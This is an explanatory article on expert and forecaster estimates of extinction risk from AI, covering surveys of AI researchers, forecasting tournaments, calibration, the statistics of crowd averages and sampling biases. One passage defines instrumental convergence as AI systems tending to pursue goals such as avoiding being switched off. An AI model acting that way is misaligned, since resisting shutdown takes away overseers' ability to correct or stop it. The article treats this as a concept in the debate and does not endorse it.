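# Expert Estimates of Extinction Risk from AI: Overconfidence, Crowd Averages and How to Read Them

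## What is being estimated, and when a crowd is wiser than its members

Expert estimates of extinction risk from AI are the probabilities that AI researchers, forecasters and people who work on AI safety give for AI killing everyone or doing comparable permanent harm. One person's estimate is informally called their p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from prominent people that range from 0% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to close to 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). Surveys and forecasting tournaments ask many people and report a typical answer, usually the median or the mean.

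Typical answers differ between groups too. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a meeting of people who work on existential risk gave a median of 25%, but their question covered every cause and counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

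Waiting will not settle which forecasts were right. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to check them. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will favor a forecast of 0.38% over one of 25% by a factor of only about 1.3 (the survival probabilities, 0.996 divided by 0.75), because survival was likely under both. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes."

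### Outcomes, dates and conditions

Some of the disagreement arises because the questions cover different outcomes. The tournament counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction, even if a few thousand people survived. Most surveys don't define extinction. The 2023 survey of AI researchers also used a broader outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Someone who thinks AI is much more likely to leave people alive but powerless than to cause extinction could answer 1% to the tournament's question and 40% to the survey's without contradiction.

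The wider outcome is close to what philosophers call an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power or prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects defining the term as human extinction alone, partly because humanity is bound to die out eventually. A 2025 review of the field, *Extinction of the human species*, notes that the category also includes a collapse from which civilization never recovers and some stranger dystopias.

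Extinction is much harder to cause than most of the disasters people associate with AI. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster need not kill everyone, because people live far apart, in different circumstances, and can adapt. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain why efforts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail. No such explanation is needed for permanent disempowerment, which could happen through a gradual transfer of authority to AI systems, without any single disaster.

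Forecasting studies often ask about a third outcome, catastrophe, which they define as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The 10% threshold is a convention, and *Extinction of the human species* cites another definition of global catastrophe that starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The five-year window matters too. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the tournament's results, points out that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population but took decades, so perhaps nothing in recorded history would count. Humanity could recover from such a catastrophe, and it could permanently lose control of its future without any mass death, so converting an estimate of one into an estimate of the other requires further assumptions.

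Questions about extinction risk differ in the causes they cover. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, users of the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average in March 2026, and AI accounted for about 3 of the 5 percentage points. Quoting the 5% as a forecast about AI would overstate their estimate of the risk from AI by about two-thirds.

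An estimate should also depend on the period it covers. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.03% chance of extinction from AI by 2050, less than a tenth of their figure for 2100. In the 2023 survey, however, the median was 5% both for researchers whose question had a 100-year limit and for those whose question had no limit. The researchers may expect any such event to come within 100 years, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

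A conditional question asks respondents to assume that something will happen. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of an expert panel in May and June 2026, gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An overall forecast has to weight each figure by the probability of its scenario. Someone who accepted both figures, thought slow and rapid progress equally likely and ruled out anything in between would have an overall forecast of 6%. With a 90% chance of slow progress and a 10% chance of rapid progress, the forecast would be 2.8%. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous advanced AI would be and still report different risks, because they disagree about when it will arrive.

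### Calibration and overconfidence

A forecast of 10% is not wrong just because the event happens. Forecasters can show that their percentages mean something only over many questions, and the usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the events that a well-calibrated person puts at 10%, about one in ten happens. Suppose that two invented forecasters each answer 120 yes-or-no questions and use only three probabilities:

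| Stated probability | Number of questions | Forecaster A: events that happened | Forecaster B: events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 (10%) | 10 (20%) |
| 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
| 90% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 40 (80%) |

A is perfectly calibrated. B is overconfident because B's probabilities are closer to 0% and 100% than B's knowledge supports. B would have done better to say 20% and 80%. A person can be well calibrated without knowing much, though. Half of the 120 events happened in each case, so someone who answered 50% to every question would also have been perfectly calibrated, but their answers would have been useless.

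Calibration is hard to check for probabilities near zero. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, which is also the result one would expect if the true risks were far smaller. There is no such series of cases for human extinction, so researchers can check forecasters only on other, shorter-range questions and then ask how far the results apply to extinction.

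Psychologists use the word "overconfidence" for several different mistakes, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated. A student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three has overestimated his performance. A student who thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her is wrong about her rank. People who give a range for the length of the Nile and say they are 90% sure of it tend to make the range too narrow. In studies of this kind, the 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

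These mistakes do not reliably go together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks both errors reverse. Overly narrow ranges are more persistent, so a forecaster may be modest about his skill and still give a probability of extinction that is far too close to zero. The findings about ranges also do not transfer directly to extinction risk. A range for the length of the Nile can be checked against the river's actual length, but if somebody puts the risk of extinction at "between 1% and 10%," no later measurement will reveal a true percentage to compare with the range.

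General evidence that people are overconfident is not enough to show that a particular small estimate is too small. If everyone is overconfident in B's sense, a stated risk of 0.1% should rise and one of 99% should fall. But Moore and Healy also cite studies in which people overestimate small risks, such as the risk of injury in a terrorist attack or of dying in the coming year.

### Why an average can beat the people in it

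If individual forecasts are unreliable, an obvious remedy is to average them. In the classic example, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) examined 787 of the entry cards and reported a median guess of 1,207 lb against an actual weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found copying errors. The ox weighed 1,197 lb and the median guess was 1,208 lb, so the error was 11 lb, slightly more than Galton reported. But the mean guess was 1,197 lb, exactly right. Individual guesses were typically off by about 62 lb, their standard deviation around that correct mean.

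There is some simple algebra behind this. Write θ for the truth, x for each guess and c for the average of the guesses. Then:

(c − θ)² = average of (x − θ)² − average of (x − c)²

The squared error of a crowd's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their answers, measured as the average squared distance from the crowd's average. Suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 2, 4 and 9. Their average is 5, which misses by 5, so its squared error is 25. The members' squared errors are 64, 36 and 1, which average 33.67. The squared distances of their guesses from 5 are 9, 1 and 16, which average 8.67. Subtracting 8.67 from 33.67 gives 25, the squared error of the average.

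We can see why this always works by splitting each person's error into two parts: the guess minus the average guess, and the average guess minus the truth. Squaring their sum gives both squares plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero over the group because differences from an average always add up to zero. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, applied the idea to committees of neural networks. Scott Page, who studies collective decision-making at the University of Michigan, calls it the diversity prediction theorem.

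Since the spread can never be negative, the group's average never does worse than a member picked at random would be expected to do. It can easily do worse than the best member, as it does here, where the person who guessed 9 is closer to the truth. The theorem's name is also easy to misread. As *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains, the more diverse of two groups has the more accurate average only if their members are equally accurate to begin with. If the three people had guessed 0, 4 and 8, their guesses would have been more spread out (10.67 instead of 8.67), but their average would have been 4, which is further from the truth.

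The identity applies to probabilities too, with the truth set at 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take forecasts of 1%, 5% and 24%, which average 10%. If the event does not happen, the squared error of the average is 0.01 and the members' average squared error is about 0.02. If it does happen, the figures are 0.81 and 0.82. Averaging improves the score by the same 0.01 either way, because the spread of the answers does not depend on the outcome. This is a real reason to prefer the average to a forecaster chosen at random. It is no reason at all to think that 10% is close to the right probability. (The ordinary average is also only one of several ways to combine probabilities, and the choice makes a large difference when the numbers are small.)

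### Shared errors and social influence

In the example with a truth of 10, the three guesses were off by −8, −6 and −1. We can split these into a shared error of −5 and individual errors of −3, −1 and +4. Averaging cancels the individual errors but leaves the shared error, which would remain even if a thousand more people made guesses with the same lean.

In Page's formula, the expected squared error of the average of n people's estimates is the square of their average bias, plus the variance of their errors divided by n, plus (n − 1)/n times the covariance, which measures how far their errors move together. Only the middle term shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows. Suppose there is no bias, each person's errors have a variance of 100, and the covariance between any two people is 30. Ten people then have an expected squared error of 37, and a thousand people have one of about 30. Even a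 very large crowd of this kind is only about as accurate as three or four people whose errors are independent. If the respondents to a survey trained in the same field and have read the same arguments, a sample of more than a thousand may therefore carry much less information than its size suggests.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that standard accounts of the wisdom of crowds assume people are right on average and their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Real crowds seldom fully meet those conditions, but averaging can still help when people have some relevant knowledge and their errors are at least partly independent. Galton's contest came close to the standard conditions because many entrants were butchers and farmers, the fee deterred joke entries, and the judgments were, in Galton's words, "uninfluenced by oratory."

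Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see each other's answers. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, six factual questions on topics such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, students saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing about the others, depending on the condition.

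When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged, but their collective error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up further from the middle of the group's answers and closer to the edge, while the students grew more confident. They shared an error even before they saw each other's answers. The first-round answers were so skewed that Lorenz and colleagues averaged them with the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of very large guesses, and this average was below the true value on all six questions.

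By contrast, *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), a reply to the Zurich experiment, cites earlier work in which feedback in the form of statistics or arguments made estimates more accurate. Differences in the crowds' initial estimates probably explain some of the conflict. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, when a crowd's initial estimates lean to one side, social influence gathers them more tightly around the wrong value, and the result can look like agreement.

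People who estimate extinction risk are worse off than the students in one respect, since nobody can tell them the right answer after the fifth round. They also know a good deal about each other's views, because many well-known figures have made theirs public. Even so, when specialists and superforecasters in the tournament exchanged arguments for four months, with incentives to share their best ones, Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially moved the other. This persistent disagreement does not show that their estimates are independent. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a 2025 study by Field that found two polarized camps among AI experts and traced part of the disagreement to how much people had been exposed to the main safety arguments. If errors are shared within each camp, the average depends heavily on how many people from each one take part. In *Results from an adversarial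 collaboration on AI risk*, a concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The mean of those two views is about 10% if equal numbers of people hold them, and about 2% if there are nine skeptics for every concerned participant.

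## Questionnaires sent to AI researchers and safety workers

The most widely quoted averages come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they may be out of date. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and that the mean was 18.3%. Across this question and two variants of it, 51% of the 1,489 researchers who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

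AI Impacts writes to everyone it can find who has recently published at certain leading conferences and journals, rather than picking experts by reputation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, describes the procedure. For 2023 the team collected about 21,800 names from five conferences and one journal and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied. The team first offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied substantially more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It also sent several reminders.

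| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Replies | Response rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two conferences, chosen at random | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 2,052 (1,580 analyzed) | 10% | 10% |

The medians for 2022 to 2024 come from the general question about extinction or disempowerment. Only 149 people received that question in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023. The 2016 median comes from a different question, which AI Impacts has kept in later surveys. The question asks respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)"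 to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)."

In 2023 respondents' estimates for the extremely bad outcome had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. Each respondent also answered one of the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random, and between 41% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the version. The often-quoted finding that 38% to 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction comes from these results.

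In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. On the five-outcome question, the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to the worst outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean probability they gave it fell from 14% to 9%.

Zhang and colleagues got a lower figure when they surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 took part, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. The two results are hard to compare because Zhang's team reworded many questions and changed the definition of human-level AI, as AI Impacts points out in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

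### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

For the general question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, examined the raw data and found that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Answers cannot go below zero, so half of them lie between 0% and 5%, and the other half range from 5% to 100%.

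A made-up example with ten respondents reproduces the gap between the median and the mean. Suppose they answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%. The two highest answers account for nearly three-quarters of the mean (120 of the 163 total points). If the person at 80% came down to 60%, the mean would fall to 14.3% and the median would stay at 5%.

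At the low end, the mean hardly changes whether a skeptic says 1% or one in a million. The median, by contrast, would still be 5% even if the four people above it all said 100%. Both are valid summaries, since the median gives the middle person's answer and the mean reflects how worried the worried people are. Which one makes the better forecast is a separate mathematical question.

The median can also jump when answers shift only slightly, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%, with few in between. Across the three direct questions, the share of answers at 10% or higher rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. That shift of four or five percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, while the mean for the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. It would be misleading to report that researchers' concern doubled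 in a year. Even the small increase may partly reflect who answered, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

A single figure also suggests more agreement than there is. Kauk asked 241 language models the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models probably repeat an average of what people have written, including the published surveys. As Kauk notes, their answers may suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans.

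### Criticism of the Expert Survey and the replies to it

Nine out of ten invited researchers did not reply in 2024. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. For example, 250 of 1,000 invited researchers might put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. If 50 of them replied, along with 50 of the other 750, the response rate would be 10%, and the worried group would make up half of the respondents but only a quarter of those invited. Worried researchers would have to reply three times as often as the rest (20% against about 7%), which is a large difference but possible when so few people reply.

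Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to its critics in 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology, before the 2024 results came out. Grace first argues that a 15% response rate is ordinary. In Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys, the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the team did a poor job, but it doesn't settle whether the sample is biased, since a survey with an ordinary response rate can still be biased.

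Grace's evidence about what people knew when they decided whether to take part is more relevant. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Human extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, many of them probably before that page. Some recipients may have recognized the organizers and guessed that the survey would ask about risk. In 2022 Grace tried different logos and affiliations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and found no systematic difference in the response rate, though Grace adds that this was not a careful experiment.

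The best evidence on this point comes from respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. They had at most discussed the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a few times, so worry about AI is unlikely to be why they spent a quarter of an hour on a questionnaire. Their median was also 5%, and only about one in ten of all respondents called the subject a particular interest. Committed safety advocates therefore cannot be the reason the 2023 median was as high as 5%. But it is harder to regard 5% as a product of expertise if people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else.

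This check would also miss a different kind of selection. Researchers who regard all speculation about the distant future as a waste of time may be missing from every subgroup, including the one that has thought little about AI risk, and they would presumably give low numbers if pressed. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined its survey to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them had declined because they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve answers are too few to estimate how common such reasons are, but they show that some people stay away because of their opinions.

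Some measurable biases work in the opposite direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied 16% less often than average and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation probably made the sample look slightly less worried. Women replied about a third less often than average and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited, which limits the effect. Both gaps in response rate are much smaller than the threefold difference in the example above, although opinion could affect response rates more than gender or education does.

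AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the extinction question, and only about a quarter answered the version with a 100-year limit. A second criticism mistakenly assumes that the rest skipped it. At least 90% of the people who saw any ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Grace shows that even if the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the question were the least concerned people in the sample, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

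The complaint that asking about extinction suggests the idea to respondents is harder to dismiss. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts asks researchers to put a probability on extinction, and connects the subject with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Grace answers that half of the respondents were asked about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. That may reduce the effect of question order, but the survey still has to ask for a probability of extinction to get one.

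Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. In the 2024 Expert Survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought so about powerful AI systems with badly set goals. A high median on the extinction question is therefore poor evidence that AI researchers worry mostly about extinction, since a person can put extinction at 10% and still worry more about something that is already happening.

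Critics have also pointed out that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that about $100,000 went to respondents to reduce bias. The team registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance and published the questions and anonymized answers, so anyone who suspects a slanted analysis can redo it.

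Grace also concedes that nobody knows how much of a respondent's 10% refers to literal extinction and how much to a future in which people survive without power. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, so headlines that call the result a "risk of extinction" may overstate what they meant. Grace accepts, too, that some non-response bias may remain. One way to measure it would be to pay some invited researchers much more than $50 and see whether the additional people who reply give different answers.

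The most basic objection is that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the long-run future, so the survey makes guesses look like expertise. AI Impacts largely agrees about the forecasts, because researchers' answers are so far apart that most of them must be far from the truth, whatever it is. Grace still defends the survey because it disproves the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried, and because governments have to act on somebody's guesses anyway.

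Questionnaires are the right tool for measuring opinion. If non-response has not biased the results too much, the Expert Survey shows that around half of the people who publish at the venues it sampled would give 10% or more when asked. Even with a 100% response rate, it could not show whether the researchers are well calibrated.

### Surveys of people who work on AI safety

People who work on reducing the risk give higher estimates. The 59 people who gave a median of 25% in February 2026 were leaders and prominent thinkers about to attend a summit on existential risk. Their mean for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 34%. They were selected in several ways, having chosen the field, been invited by the organizers, filled in the survey and agreed to have their answers published. They also expected advanced AI soon, with a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance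 of artificial general intelligence. The researchers in the 2024 Expert Survey gave 2042 for a 50% chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The definitions differ, but disagreement about dates may explain some of the gap in risk estimates.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent a survey to 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean 30%. He also asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30% and the mean 40%. The future could be drastically less valuable without anyone dying, so these answers and those from 2026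 do not form a trend.

A commenter on Bensinger's report, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions had all produced notably lower averages. Anonymity alone therefore could not explain the difference. The choice of respondents and the wording of the questions are more likely reasons.

### Who enters the field, who stays and who refuses to answer

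Someone who thinks the risk from AI is 0.1% has little reason to spend a career reducing it. A survey of safety workers will therefore find high estimates even if the arguments for them are weak. The effect can be very strong when people select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event about AI risk at Harvard University gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event, about three times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. The audience answered an adapted version of the Expert Survey's general question. The wording, the answer format and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

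Interviews with insiders have the same weakness. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%. Palisade acknowledges that the group is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

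Selection can also push estimates down. Researchers who become convinced that AI will probably kill everyone have a reason to stop building it, so those who remain will tend to be unconvinced. People who expect the technology to do great good are also more likely to enter the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the limits of expert surveys, which may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. But this sorting is far from complete. Nanda gives a high estimate and stays in the field, though he says he would leave if he did not believe his work was reducing the danger.

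The Expert Survey probably also reaches too few employees of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. A person who expects faster progress may see more danger in it or more benefit, so adding company staff to the Expert Survey could raise or lower its median.

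If safety workers know something that other researchers do not, their higher estimates deserve extra weight. The best evidence on this is Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts. Field found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Similarly, in the Expert Survey, people who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

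Field's survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether reading the arguments would make the skeptics worry more or whether people who are already worried go looking for the arguments. Some skeptics may also have read the arguments, found them weak and forgotten the vocabulary. With 111 respondents, the study is too small to show how common each group is among AI researchers in general. To find out whether the arguments change minds, a researcher would have to present them to a random half of a group and compare the two halves.

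Survey averages leave out people who decline to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts whether advanced AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60% to 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said too little is known to make any estimate.

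There is no neutral way to count people who don't give a number. Suppose that 30 out of 50 people give a number and 16 of the 30 say 10% or more. A majority of the estimates are then 10% or higher, but fewer than a third of the people asked gave an estimate that high. Leaving out the other 20 assumes they would have answered like the rest. Entering them as 0% would also be wrong, because a person who thinks nobody can know the risk has not said it is small.

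## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction platforms

Respondents to the Expert Survey spend about 15 minutes on it, and nobody questions their answers. By contrast, the 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had months to study the same questions, write out their reasons and argue with people who disagreed, and they could earn money for doing this well. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. ChatGPT came out a month later, so the results predate most of the recent progress in AI.

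### How the tournament worked

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, and 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that about 500 people applied and that research assistants judged who counted as an expert. He calls the result a convenience sample, made up of people who heard about the project and were willing to give it four months. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median therefore can't be taken as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

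The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. In the third stage, the institute merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team reviewed the other teams' conclusions. Everyone had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. They also had to explain their forecasts, and by the end they had written more than five million words.

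For the short-range questions, the institute set money aside to pay people in 2024 and 2030 according to a proper scoring rule, under which people can expect to earn the most by giving the probability they believe. Suppose a forecast earns $100 minus $100 times its squared error, and you believe an event has a 30% chance of happening. You can expect to earn $79 if you say 30%, but only $75 if you say 10% or 50%.

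Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for extinction. They can collect only if humanity survives, and in that case 0% is the best answer, so even someone who believed the risk was 30% would earn most by answering 0%. The year 2100 is also too far away for a payment to motivate many people. For the long-range questions, the institute therefore gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Participants could also earn money by predicting what others would answer.

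### The results for AI

Rose Hadshar, who summarized the AI results together with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

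Both groups thought AI was several times more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Participants who gave low estimates of extinction argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Those who gave higher estimates listed ways it could happen, such as biological weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that AI might only have to succeed once.

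The AI experts' median for extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' median for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. In percentage points, however, the gap widens from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. Which measure matters depends on the purpose. A government that would act on any risk above 1% would act on neither group's median for 2030, and only on the AI experts' median for 2100.

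Both groups put the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. People can estimate those risks from a long natural record. The experts gave much higher numbers than the other group for AI and nuclear war, where there is no record of extinctions to count.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. They may believe that AI will make the other dangers worse. Their answers on AI may also partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, formed long before the tournament.

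Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only some of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked 78 of the superforecasters and about two dozen AI experts to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or transform the economy as much, exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high as the superforecasters'. The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everybody answered the second survey.

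The superforecasters' two answers are also hard to reconcile. In the tournament, their median arrival date for an advanced AI system with a long list of abilities was 2060. Someone who gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2070, and put the risk at 1% if it came, should estimate the overall risk at 0.5% or more, which is more than double what the median superforecaster gave. The definitions of advanced AI differed, and medians of separate questions need not be consistent with each other. But an estimate this small can easily double depending on how a person arrives at it.

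Despite all this, the two groups had similar priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an additional $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only once, in the second survey, when dividing $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

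### How far apart the individual answers were

The medians don't show most of the disagreement. The institute published the raw answers, and among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty, but two were far lower. For 2030, the AI experts' highest answer was about 10 billion times their lowest.

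The figure of 11 orders of magnitude leaves out the people who answered exactly 0%. Some of them may have thought extinction from AI was impossible, while others may have rounded down a very small number. Zero cannot be plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by ten, so an analyst who wants to include the zeros has to assign them an arbitrary value, such as one in a quadrillion. Any measure of spread that uses this value is then partly arbitrary too, but dropping the zeros makes the group look more united than it was. The choice of value does not affect the median of 0.38%.

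The people who gave the lowest estimates probably could not tell such small probabilities apart. Someone who says one in a billion would act the same way as someone who says one in a trillion, and could probably give the same reasons. Karger points out that few things in daily life teach people what such numbers mean, and the institute found that members of the public gave far lower estimates when it changed the format of the question. Some of the 11 orders of magnitude is therefore likely to be a difference in how people express "almost certainly not." The disagreement between tournament participants who said 0.1% and those who said 30% is harder to explain away.

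### Why months of argument changed so little

In their first, private forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, superforecasters gave a median of 0.5% and AI experts 6%. The final medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell. The superforecasters' median also fell, which on its own would have widened the gap.

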